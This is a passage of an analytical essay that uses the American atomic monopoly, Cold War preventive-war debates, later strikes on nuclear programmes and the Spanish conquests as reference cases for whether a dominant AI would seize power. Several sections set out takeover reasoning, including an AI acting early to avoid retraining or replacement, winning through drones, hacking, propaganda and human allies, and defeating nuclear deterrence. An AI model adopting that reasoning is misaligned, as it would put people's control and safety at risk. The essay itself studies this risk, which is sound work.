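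Truman answered the advocates in a national broadcast on 1 September, calling aggressive or preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech summarises his position as rejecting both appeasement and preventive war.

Silverstone considers 1950 the best evidence from the early Cold War that a norm against preventive war shaped American policy. He notes that when Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address, he gave only moral and political reasons and did not mention bombs or bombers. But Truman had good reasons to say this whatever he believed. If he had privately wished to attack, he was unlikely to tell Stalin so in a public broadcast. In the same speech he was trying to keep China out of the Korean War, and he was leading a coalition that most of the United Nations supported. NSC-68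 had also advised that announcements of the American build-up should stress its defensive character.

Truman's other remarks are more personal but no easier to interpret. *Truman refuses to rule out atomic weapons* recounts that during the Korean War he would not rule out using the bomb, yet called it "a terrible weapon" that should not be used on innocent men, women and children. In his 1953 farewell address to Congress, he described nuclear war as impossible for "rational men", which is closer to a claim about prudence than about morality. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was looking back at the late 1940s through the later idea of deterrence, although planners at the time were thinking about how to win a war.

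### Eisenhower

Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, also rejected preventive war, according to Silverstone, although proposals for it kept reaching high levels of the government until the mid-1950s. But he did not rule out using atomic weapons first. In a memorandum of 8 December 1954 from the White House (1954), he insisted that American forces could stay in Europe only if the United States remained free to use atomic weapons first when those forces were under threat.

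So both presidents kept to a rule against starting a war, but neither adopted a rule against being the first to use atomic weapons once a war had begun. If American conduct is a model for an AI, it is the model of an actor that would not attack unprovoked but kept its most destructive option ready in case others attacked. How safe such an AI would be depends a great deal on what it counts as an attack, which the Bikini board wanted to define to include an enemy's preparations.

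### Why a document with two reasons cannot settle the matter

NSC-68 argued that an attack would probably fail and that Americans would find it repugnant. If either reason was enough on its own, removing the other would not have changed the decision, and nobody can tell from the decision which one was decisive. The paper would look the same if the moral reason was decisive and the military one was included to persuade the generals, or if the military reason was decisive and the moral one made the conclusion easier to accept. If NSC-68 would probably have listed both reasons in either case, the likelihood ratio from its listing both is close to one.

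The drafters did claim that the moral and political considerations, which they introduced with "apart from this", were enough on their own to rule out an attack. That is some evidence of preference, but it is weak because they also believed that an attack would not work. They may have been sincere and still have chosen differently if they had expected it to succeed.

We could separate the two reasons only with a case in which the attack looked easy but the moral objection remained, or the reverse. The years from 1945 to 1950 do not provide one. American forces were far stronger under Eisenhower, which removed part of the practical objection, but the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike back created a new one. Silverstone reports that NSC-68 predicted a Soviet arsenal of 200 bombs by mid-1954.

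A closer test of the moral norm came in 2002, when Congress authorised war against Iraq, which was far weaker than the Soviet Union had ever been. Silverstone reports that 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House voted in favour, and he found that opponents' main reason was a moral objection to attacking without an imminent threat. Restraint did not last once the practical obstacle had mostly disappeared, so either the norm had faded by then or it had never been strong enough to stop a war that looked easy to win. The comparison is far from exact, though, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 had also frightened Americans.

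### How historians divide the credit

Scholars have not agreed on why the United States held back. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an article on nuclear weapons in American strategy, concludes that neither theories nor histories have fully explained important choices American leaders made about the bomb.

Silverstone's 2003 paper identifies three studies that look most closely at why the United States did not attack. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* examines how American leaders thought about their shrinking nuclear lead between 1949 and 1954. By Silverstone's account, it and a study by Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel conclude that practical obstacles and moral opposition both played a part. The third study, by George Quester, firmly credits democratic norms.

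Silverstone himself argued that American forces were so limited before 1949 that the country's moral limits "were never truly put to the test". This is the main point for sceptics who stress American weakness, and official studies at the time supported it. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a military assessment of an atomic air offensive, predicted that bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and would make most of its people more willing to fight.

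His later book, *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007), gives the norm more credit. It covers the early Cold War through the 2003 Iraq war, and the publisher's description says the norm had a "decisive restraining effect" on how the United States met the growth of Soviet power. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the norm restrained the United States mainly after 1949, when American capability was growing and Truman had to answer advocates of preventive war in public. In that case, it is weaker evidence about the monopoly than about the years that followed. The Carnegie Council's 2007 announcement of the book calls the norm "once unassailable" and "powerless by 2003", which would make it less durable than people would want a similar value in an AI to be.

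The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons grew gradually after 1945, and that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why countries have not used them since. This taboo differs from a norm against starting wars, since a country could observe the taboo and still invade its neighbours with tanks. NSC-30 and Allen's memorandum suggest that the taboo was weak in 1948. That is consistent with her account of gradual growth, but it means that the taboo cannot explain much of the American restraint during the monopoly.

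Some people also made moral arguments for attacking. Silverstone quotes the anti-communist writer James Burnham, who argued that if war was coming anyway, a sudden blow that saved lives would be "morally obligatory". Russell's ultimatum rested on similar reasoning. Someone who cared about human life and believed that a worse war was otherwise certain could persuade himself to attack. An AI with humane values and great confidence in its forecasts could do the same.

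### What each cause would require of an AI

Moral revulsion would restrain an AI only if the AI objected to harm in itself, and still objected when it had much to gain from harming people. To refuse a bloodless takeover, as in Bostrom's push-button case, it would also have to object to ruling people without their consent. Hardly anyone in Washington had to consider whether such rule was wrong apart from the harm involved, although the government's unwillingness to make atomic threats may point to some dislike of coercion.

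**National identity** appears in Truman's line about dictators and in former War Secretary Henry Stimson's remark, quoted by Silverstone, that "Americans as conquerors would be tragically miscast". The equivalent in an AI would be a stable self-image that excludes domination and that the AI wants to live up to. Developers might be able to train something like this into a system. But Matthews drew the opposite lesson from the same national history, so the self-image would also have to be hard to reinterpret, even when the AI had a strong reason to.

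The documents do little to support **war-weariness** as a reason for American restraint, though it is a plausible one so soon after 1945. NSC-68 did not list it among its reasons against war, and predicted that the public would rally if war came. Allen expected Americans to demand atomic bombing to save soldiers' lives. For war-weariness to restrain an AI, past conflict would have to leave it with a lasting dislike of further conflict. An AI that had never fought anyone, or that could copy itself without the memory of having done so, would have no obvious source for that dislike.

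**Hope of agreement** explains American restraint best in the first years. While Truman was still seeking international control of atomic energy, a war would have ended the chance of getting security through negotiation. But by May 1948 the United Nations commission had reported that it saw no use in continuing, and NSC-30 quoted its report. NSC-68 said that no general settlement could be expected until the Soviet system changed, and it recommended offers to negotiate partly as a tactic for winning public support. The United States did not attack even after most of this hope had gone, so hope cannot be the whole explanation. For the same hope to restrain an AI, the AI would have to expect people to offer it terms almost as good as control, and to keep to them.

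**Belief that time favoured the West** would have made waiting sensible. Truman seems to have held this belief before the first Soviet atomic test, which came sooner than he expected. In 1950, NSC-68 described the military balance as moving against the West, but it still recommended a build-up rather than war, in the hope of gaining time for Soviet policy to change. An AI whose lead was growing would also have reason to wait, but it might act once its lead was large enough. If it expected its developers to retrain or replace it, it would have reason to act early.

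The last two causes could influence any agent that plans ahead, so they are the most likely to apply to an AI. But a large enough advantage would weaken both. An AI that can take what it wants has less need to bargain, and once its lead is overwhelming it gains little by waiting. Moral revulsion and identity could survive such an advantage, but an AI would have to acquire them, and Truman's having them gives us little reason to think it would.

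This supports 0.7, the higher of the two invented figures for how likely American restraint was if no cause of restraint is common to all capable agents. American leaders had several reasons to hold back that a machine might lack, and their doubts about victory would have restrained them even without some of the others. The table includes those doubts, although they concern opportunity rather than preference.

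| Proposed cause | Strength of the American evidence | Condition for transfer to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral revulsion | Moderate for unprovoked attack, weak for the bomb itself | It objects to harming people and to ruling them without consent, whatever it would gain |
| National identity | Moderate in 1950, mostly from public statements; thin before that | It has a stable self-image that excludes domination and resists reinterpretation |
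| War-weariness | Weak | Past conflict leaves it with a lasting dislike of more |
| Hope of agreement | Moderate until about 1948, weak afterwards | It expects people to offer and keep terms nearly as good as control |
| Belief that time favoured the West | Moderate before the Soviet test, weak afterwards | Its lead is secure, and it does not simply wait for a better moment to take over |
| Doubt that an attack would succeed | Strong | A takeover would still be risky or costly for it |

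## What other dominant powers did with their advantage

The American documents of 1945 to 1950 cannot show whether scruples or doubts about success held the government back, because officials had both. Other cases come closer to separating the two. The United States later faced opponents it could attack with little fear of defeat, and some conquerors of earlier centuries had no wish to hold back.

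### Japan in 1945

The United States used its atomic monopoly against Japan before it showed any restraint. It destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, killing well over a hundred thousand people. Japan had no atomic bomb and could not retaliate in kind. The two countries were already at war, so the bombings are weak evidence about whether a dominant power would attack in peacetime.

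After World War II, American officials governed Japan until 1952 and drafted a new constitution for it, then gave up control but kept military bases. In one way this is better evidence that the United States preferred restraint than its decision not to attack Moscow, because it already held Japan and could have gone on ruling it. But it also had practical reasons to give up control, since it wanted an ally in Asia against the communist powers and occupations are expensive. An AI that needed no allies and could govern cheaply would not have those reasons.

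### China in 1963 and 1964

By the early 1960s the United States had an enormous nuclear arsenal, while China had a nuclear programme but no bomb. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking that programme. The head of his arms control agency remembered him thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the decade.

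In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a study of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. In June Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary about a White House meeting on the test ban talks. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities, a passage missing from the State Department's published version, according to Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). Kennedy also hoped for Moscow's help, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned him down.

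McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the documents show that he himself passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and sounded out Soviet diplomats. Bundy is also the source of the judgement that Truman felt secure in a long American lead, so his accounts of presidential restraint deserve some caution.

The main case against attacking came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He argued in 1963 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach America. The following April he compared four ways of attacking: American bombers, Taiwanese bombers, agents already in China, and Taiwanese sabotage teams dropped from the air. He listed the drawbacks:

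- American intelligence might not have found all the targets.
- A successful attack would buy perhaps four or five years.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.
- Critics would accuse the United States of racism and of risking a wider war.

The worry about intelligence was justified. He thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and might never work, but it had been producing highly enriched uranium since January.

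On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson met four senior advisers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, they tentatively decided against an unprovoked American strike but left open joint action with Moscow. China tested its bomb a month later. Burr and Richelson attribute Johnson's decision mainly to his fear of a war with China, and think the coming election made inaction more attractive.

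Moral objections hardly appear in this debate. Robert Johnson treated accusations of wrongdoing as a source of political damage, much as NSC-68 had. Kennedy's interest in an anonymous aircraft is more worrying, because the aircraft's whole attraction was that it would avoid the consequences. He wanted a small version of the button in Bostrom's push-button case.

The president changed during this debate, which did not happen during the atomic monopoly. Kennedy encouraged planning for an attack, while his successor, Lyndon Johnson, avoided one. Burr and Richelson think nobody can know what Kennedy would have done in 1964, but American restraint seems to have depended partly on who was in office. Still, neither man wanted to rule China. Bundy refused to back a Taiwanese invasion of the mainland even while he discussed with Taiwanese officials how to slow China's nuclear programme.

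### The United States without a peer

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys what it did about other countries' nuclear plants. It had bombed many Iraqi facilities during the Gulf War earlier that year. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at another to punish Iraq for obstructing United Nations inspectors, and in December 1998 it and Britain bombed Iraq again. It also considered attacking North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

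In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed it "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would have caused "severe blowback". So he declined, and Israel bombed the reactor. His refusal comes close to the test that NSC-68 could not provide, because the attack looked easy and military weakness cannot explain his decision. A norm against unannounced attack did have some force, but by Bush's own account it mattered because of how other people would react.

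The same kind of calculation kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in the Gulf War, though it had hundreds of them on ships and air bases in the region. MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995) reports that commanders considered openly threatening to use them but dropped the idea because, according to General Colin Powell, the political harm outweighed the military gains.

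The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and in February 2026 it joined Israel in a surprise attack on Iran that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The administration gave several reasons for the attack, including preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon. Since 1991 the United States has attacked weaker countries fairly often, but it has annexed none of them and has used no nuclear weapons. It is true that the United States has not tried to conquer the world since 1945, but that description omits much of what matters to people in the weaker countries.

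### What predicts an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps explained on the political science site Good Authority that they included every case they knew of in which a government considered an attack and decided against it. This makes their dataset less prone than a list of famous decisions to the bias that comes from selecting cases by their outcome.

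States attacked nuclear facilities sixteen times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars that had already begun. Allied forces raided a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq struck each other's reactors in the 1980s. States also often came close to attacking but did not. Fuhrmann writes that Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, and in the 1970s it asked the United States to help it attack South Africa's nuclear programme.

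Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a target, or consider attacking it, when they had a history of violent conflict with it, when it had a highly autocratic government, and when the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. A later team reran their data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of about 1.006. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that past violence was the cause.

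In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they felt threatened enough. This is hard to reconcile with Bush's memoirs, or with Indian officials' statements that they had feared condemnation. Perhaps leaders mention such consequences when the threat does not seem urgent and ignore them when it does. If so, memoirs and policy papers exaggerate how much those consequences mattered.

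Fuhrmann points out that an American attack on Britain's nuclear programme in the early 1950s would have been unthinkable, although it would have preserved an American advantage. Israel left Algeria's programme alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. These cases suggest looking less at how strong an AI is and more at how it sees the people around it. A dominant AI on good terms with people might tolerate their efforts to build other powerful systems. One that regarded those efforts as a threat to its existence would be closer to Israel's position when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981.

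*Unfair fights*, a study that combines bargaining models of war with data on rivals seeking nuclear weapons, finds that preventive conflict becomes more likely as the gap in power widens. The risk is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak state that is growing stronger. People building a rival AI while a dominant one monitored them would fit that description well. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig counted preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found an overall upward trend.

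### Whether democracy explains the difference

The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies do not start preventive wars when a rival threatens to overtake them. They accommodate a rival that is also a democracy and form defensive alliances against one that is not. The early Cold War fits his theory, since the United States founded NATO and did not attack the Soviet Union.

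In 2001 Jack Levy and Joseph Gochal offered Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as a counterexample to Schweller, because they regarded it as a preventive war by a democracy. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria and the American invasion of Iraq look like further counterexamples. A defender of Schweller can reply that a raid on one reactor is not a war. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. The defender can also say that Iraq in 2003 was not close to overtaking the United States.

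These replies defend the theory by limiting it to wars against strong rivals, which are also the most expensive wars. In such wars, we cannot easily tell whether democracy or expense restrained the government. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, face only weak opponents, and democracies have a much worse record of restraint against such opponents.

Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that democracy may do more to protect a country from attack than to stop it from attacking. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic target, even though democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India all built the bomb or thought about it. Fuhrmann suggests that legislatures and courts make democratic leaders seem less dangerous to others. But the attackers included democracies too, with Britain, the United States and Israel all carrying out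 strikes, as did Iran and Iraq.

### Three conquests with small forces

American leaders at least claimed not to want conquest, but writers on AI risk often turn to people who did want it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked how small European forces took control of large regions in the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo, who has since become known for his AI forecasts, warned that he was no historian, and he drew his summaries mostly from Wikipedia.

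| Conquest | European force | Local allies | Disease | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec empire, 1519–21 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at landing; about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Smallpox killed many on all sides | Steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to the Aztecs |
| Francisco Pizarro, Inca empire, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Some Inca generals, then puppet rulers | A devastating plague, during a civil war | Much the same as in Mexico |
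| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Crucial, and drawn from local conflicts | No part in his success | Better ships, armour and cannon, though some enemies had more guns |

Cortés and Pizarro both seized the ruler early. Cortés held the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. Pizarro got a meeting with the Inca emperor Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed him. Atahualpa had an army of about forty thousand nearby and thought he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him anyway. In Mexico, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the local peoples who had helped them win.

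Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and full training in its use would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on the Canary Islands and along the African coast. If he is right, better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, together with a moderate advantage in cunning, might be enough for an AI to take over without miraculous weapons.

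Participants in Katja Grace's reading group had argued over the same comparison earlier. One offered the Spanish in America as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Another answered that the Spanish had spread diseases they were immune to, and a third said that far more than a few hundred people had fought, since many local rebels joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too. He imagined a world war between human factions in which an AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge.

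Kokotajlo's reply answers the objection about allies fairly well. Local peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and many people today would accept help from an AI against an enemy they hated. The objection about disease is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. His essay's best evidence against the disease explanation is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso wanted only to hold strategic ports, so his case resembles a complete takeover less than the others do.

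Kokotajlo argues that the three men more or less finished their conquests without support from home. But Cortés doubled his force by defeating the Spaniards sent to arrest him and recruiting the survivors. In Peru, fighting went on until 1572, and more Spaniards kept arriving. A few hundred men could seize an emperor, but holding the empire took more men and more time. An AI that could copy itself might have less difficulty getting reinforcements.

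Kokotajlo uses the conquests of Mexico and Peru to show that a small group can take over. They are weaker evidence about whether a powerful agent would want to, because Cortés and Pizarro had set out to conquer. But they help test Bostrom's list of things that might hold a human group back. Uncertainty did not stop Cortés, who knew very little about Mexico when he invaded. Nor did fear of betrayal by his own side, although his expedition was illegal and his superiors tried to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had finished subduing Peru. Uncertainty and internal rivalry may have restrained Washington in 1948, but they do not reliably restrain people, and something else would have to restrain an AI that had no preference for restraint.

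### The choice of reference class

Forecasters often start on an unfamiliar case by looking at how frequently something happened in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. A dominant AI could belong to several reference classes, which lead to different forecasts.

Six of the cases above can be used to make a rough forecast with Laplace's rule. Three are American conduct in 1945–49, towards China in 1963–64, and after 1991, and three are the campaigns of Afonso, Cortés and Pizarro. The six exclude Japan because that war had already begun. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the count, so a short run of identical results never produces certainty. If *k* of *n* actors did something, the forecast probability that the next one will is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). None of the three American cases ended in lasting rule over others, so the forecast probability of that outcome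 is 1/5, or 20 percent. Including Afonso, who acted for the Portuguese king, extends the class to dominant states. Adding Cortés and Pizarro, who acted largely on their own account, extends it to all agents with a large advantage.

| Reference class | Imposed lasting rule | Forecast | Started an attack on a weaker side | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1 of 3 | 40% |
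| Dominant states | 1 of 4 | 33% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All agents with a large advantage | 3 of 6 | 50% | 4 of 6 | 63% |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of what an AI would do. The cases are few, three of them involve the same country, and the conquerors were included because they conquered. The percentages only show how much the forecast depends on choices made before counting the cases. It more than triples from the top-left figure to the bottom-right one without any new fact about AI. A still wider class of cases would include people's treatment of other animals, over which they have an enormous advantage, and would make the forecast bleaker.

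Bennett, in a chapter on studying nuclear risk through past cases, recommends strict criteria for picking out "negative cases", such as those in which leaders might have used nuclear weapons and did not. Similarly strict criteria would help here, and they would have to apply to conquerors too. In the earlier example of ten dominant powers, G is the claim that any capable agent has some cause of restraint. Someone who searches all ten for a conqueror finds at least one with probability 0.65 if G is true, and almost certainly if it is false. Finding one lowers confidence in G from 0.3 to about 0.22, a modest change but larger than the rise to 0.31 from finding one power that held back. Even a conqueror found by looking for one is some evidence against G, because conquest is rare if G is true.

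Democracies give the most reassuring forecast, but an AI has the weakest claim to belong with them. The widest class of dominant powers would include an AI by definition, but its members acted as they did for very different reasons. Hesse's and Bartha's conditions for a good analogy suggest choosing comparisons by what caused the actors' behavior instead. Judging from these cases, the causes that matter most are whether the actor could win without losing much, whether it needed other people's goodwill, and whether it saw the weaker side as a threat.

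An AI of the kind people fear could win with little harm to itself, would need nobody's goodwill and might see people as a threat. Bush could have destroyed the Syrian reactor easily but cared about how others would react. Lyndon Johnson expected an attack on China to seriously harm the United States, and no American president saw Britain as a threat. Cortés could not have won without his allies. No actor in this history met all three conditions, so it has no example of how an actor who did would behave, which is the case that matters most.

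## How usable the atomic monopoly was, and how usable an AI's advantage might be

American conduct between 1945 and 1949 shows a preference for restraint only if the United States could have subdued the Soviet Union without unbearable losses. For most of those years it had very few atomic bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and hardly anyone who could assemble them.

### Bombs, aircraft and crews

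Two published counts of the American stockpile differ, in some years by a factor of more than two. The lower, official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Part of the gap may come from counting at different times of year. The official figure of 50 for 1948 matches what *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports for June of that year, and the stockpile was growing so fast that a December count would have been much higher. The figures for aircraft and assembly teams are patchier, and those for January 1949 come from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

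| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, higher count | Aircraft able to carry them | Assembly teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 15 in August | no figure |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 23 around the end of the year | no figure |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 22 | 2 late in the year |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 35 in the first half | no figure |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | over 120 in January | 6 in January |

Bombs were stockpiled as parts and had to be assembled before use. In 1947 air force specialists estimated that a forward base would need sixty hours to get its first bomb into an aircraft and more than a day for each one after that, so a dozen would have taken about two weeks. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), defeating the Soviet Union was thought to need about four hundred bombs. Both counts of the stockpile show it passing four hundred only in 1951. Someone present when Truman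 learned the real numbers recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

Many war planners did not know those numbers. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the bombs, kept the figures from most officers. Battle describes a 1947 plan called Broiler, which would have dropped 34 bombs on 24 cities, seven of them on Moscow, and repeated the attack if Soviet industry kept going. The planners expected to have at least a hundred bombs, about twice as many as existed the following June. They also knew that the B-29 bomber could not reach some targets and return, so some crews would have had to fly one way.

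The January 1949 war plan, Trojan, called for dropping 147 atomic bombs on seventy cities. The United States probably had that many only in the last few months of its monopoly. In 1949, only 44 percent of the aircraft in Strategic Air Command, its long-range bomber force, were ready for combat. The United States could have done little with its atomic bombs in the years when a Soviet bomb still seemed far off.

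Truman also kept military budgets low. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget year, and he held them to about half. According to Battle, Truman feared that appearing to rearm would provoke the Soviet Union into war.

### What the attack would have done

In May 1949 a committee of six officers, two from each service, estimated what Trojan's opening attack would achieve. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study covered delivery. On that generous assumption, they expected the attack to temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It could also kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. The Soviet Union had not given in during the war against Germany, when, by the usual estimate, about ten times that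 many of its people died.

Oil was the Soviet Union's weak point. The committee thought the bombs would probably wreck about three quarters of Soviet refining and most or all of the production of high-grade aviation fuel. But the Soviet armies had fuel in stock, so the committee expected their first advances into Western Europe and the Middle East to continue largely unhindered, then slow as the fuel ran out. It did not expect surrender. It thought bombing would cause a psychological crisis that armies and propaganda could exploit if used quickly, but the United States had no army in place to exploit it.

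American intelligence knew too little about Soviet atomic plants to aim any of the bombs reserved for them, and the bombs dropped on the seventy cities were unlikely to destroy many of those plants by chance. The attack could therefore have killed millions of people and left the Soviet atomic programme mostly intact, which is especially damaging to the case for preventive war.

These estimates came out of a dispute over funding. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the navy's chief, doubted that unescorted bombers could reach targets "whose locations are not accurately known", though the navy had its own aircraft carriers to fund. Another military committee thought the damage figures were too low, but allowing for bombs that failed to reach their targets lowers them. In early 1950 an evaluation group studied a larger successor to Trojan and estimated that Soviet defences would destroy half the bombers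 by day or a third by night. Harmon and colleagues themselves calculated that if only half of Trojan's bombs arrived, the deaths and damage would fall by about half.

The committee said the advantages of using the bomb early in a war would be "transcending", since nothing else could do so much damage so fast. But it was assessing the bomb's use in a war that the Soviet Union had started, and nothing in its findings suggests that the bomb could have given the United States control of the Soviet Union.

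### After the bombing

Before it had an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could already retaliate against an American attack by occupying Western Europe. By Battle's figures, it had 175 divisions in 1948, with another 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 Western ones. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American planners took the threat seriously. American Diplomacy reports an estimate that Soviet forces could reach the Rhine within a day. If the United States had attacked, it would probably have lost the countries it most wanted to protect.

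Even a successful attack would have destroyed much of what made the Soviet Union worth controlling. American forces would then have had to occupy the world's largest country, where the bombing would have convinced most people that their government had been right about America. The committee also expected atomic bombing to set a precedent for all sides to use whatever weapons of mass destruction they had. The Joint Chiefs' draft reply was more sceptical, arguing that the Soviet Union would use such weapons whenever it suited its aims.

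Radiation played a smaller part than a modern reader might expect. The committee thought the area of dangerous radiation would lie well inside the area of blast damage. The fear that a nuclear war could ruin the climate or poison the whole planet came later, so it can't explain much of America's restraint in 1949.

An ultimatum like Russell's could have worked if the Soviets merely believed the threat. Some American officials did make informal threats. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. A formal ultimatum would have been much riskier. If Stalin had refused, Truman would have had to back down or fight a war that his own officers did not expect bombing to win. Still, an ultimatum would have been far easier to try than an attack,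 so American unwillingness to issue one is somewhat better evidence of a preference for restraint than American unwillingness to attack.

All this makes the American case weaker evidence than it first appeared. In the invented example about G, the hypothesis that any capable agent has some cause of restraint, the United States had a 0.7 probability of holding back even if G was false. If an attack looked this unpromising, that probability may be closer to 0.85. If the probability of restraint under G stays at 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls from about 1.3 to about 1.06, and our confidence in G rises only from 0.3 to 0.31.

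### When taking control is cheap

Cost was one of Bostrom's five possible restraints, and how much it restrains an actor depends on the weapon. In 1949, a war would have killed millions, probably lost Western Europe and left the Soviet government in place, so the United States gave up little by not attacking. As the weapon improves, an actor gives up more by not using it, and the temptation grows towards something like Bostrom's push-button case.

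The strength of moral objections also depends on the weapon. Battle reports that many air force leaders had moral doubts about Broiler because it aimed at cities and not only at military targets. But the bomb was a weapon for destroying cities, and Harmon and colleagues observed that much of its effect might be wasted on a small, isolated target. A weapon that disabled bomber bases and killed hardly anyone would have met the air force leaders' objection, and they might then have recommended using it. Their doubts are real evidence that they didn't want to burn cities, but not of a broader preference for restraint.

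The damage to reputation might not shrink in the same way, because people could still resent and resist a bloodless takeover. An AI would avoid this problem only if it could hide what it had done, persuade people to accept it, or manage without their cooperation.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Anyone who tried to dominate the world today would have to contend with other countries' nuclear weapons, which the United States did not face in 1945. A country with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. People disagree about whether AI could remove that capability. The debate is mostly about governments using AI, but an AI acting for itself would have to deal with the same weapons.

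Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out the sceptical case in a November 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. Lalwani listed three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater makes radar of little use, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy thought AI might help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, directing fleets of underwater drones, or breaking into the systems a navy uses to track its own submarines. But the defender can jam the sensors, or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through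 an underwater loudspeaker.

The attacker also has to find every submarine. If a country has ten at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, which is more than the official American stockpile of 1949.

Missiles on trucks are easier targets. Governments parade them, so there are plenty of pictures to train AI on, and the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can read. AI could greatly shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. But defenders can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, deploying dummy launchers, and driving the trucks faster or moving them under cloud.

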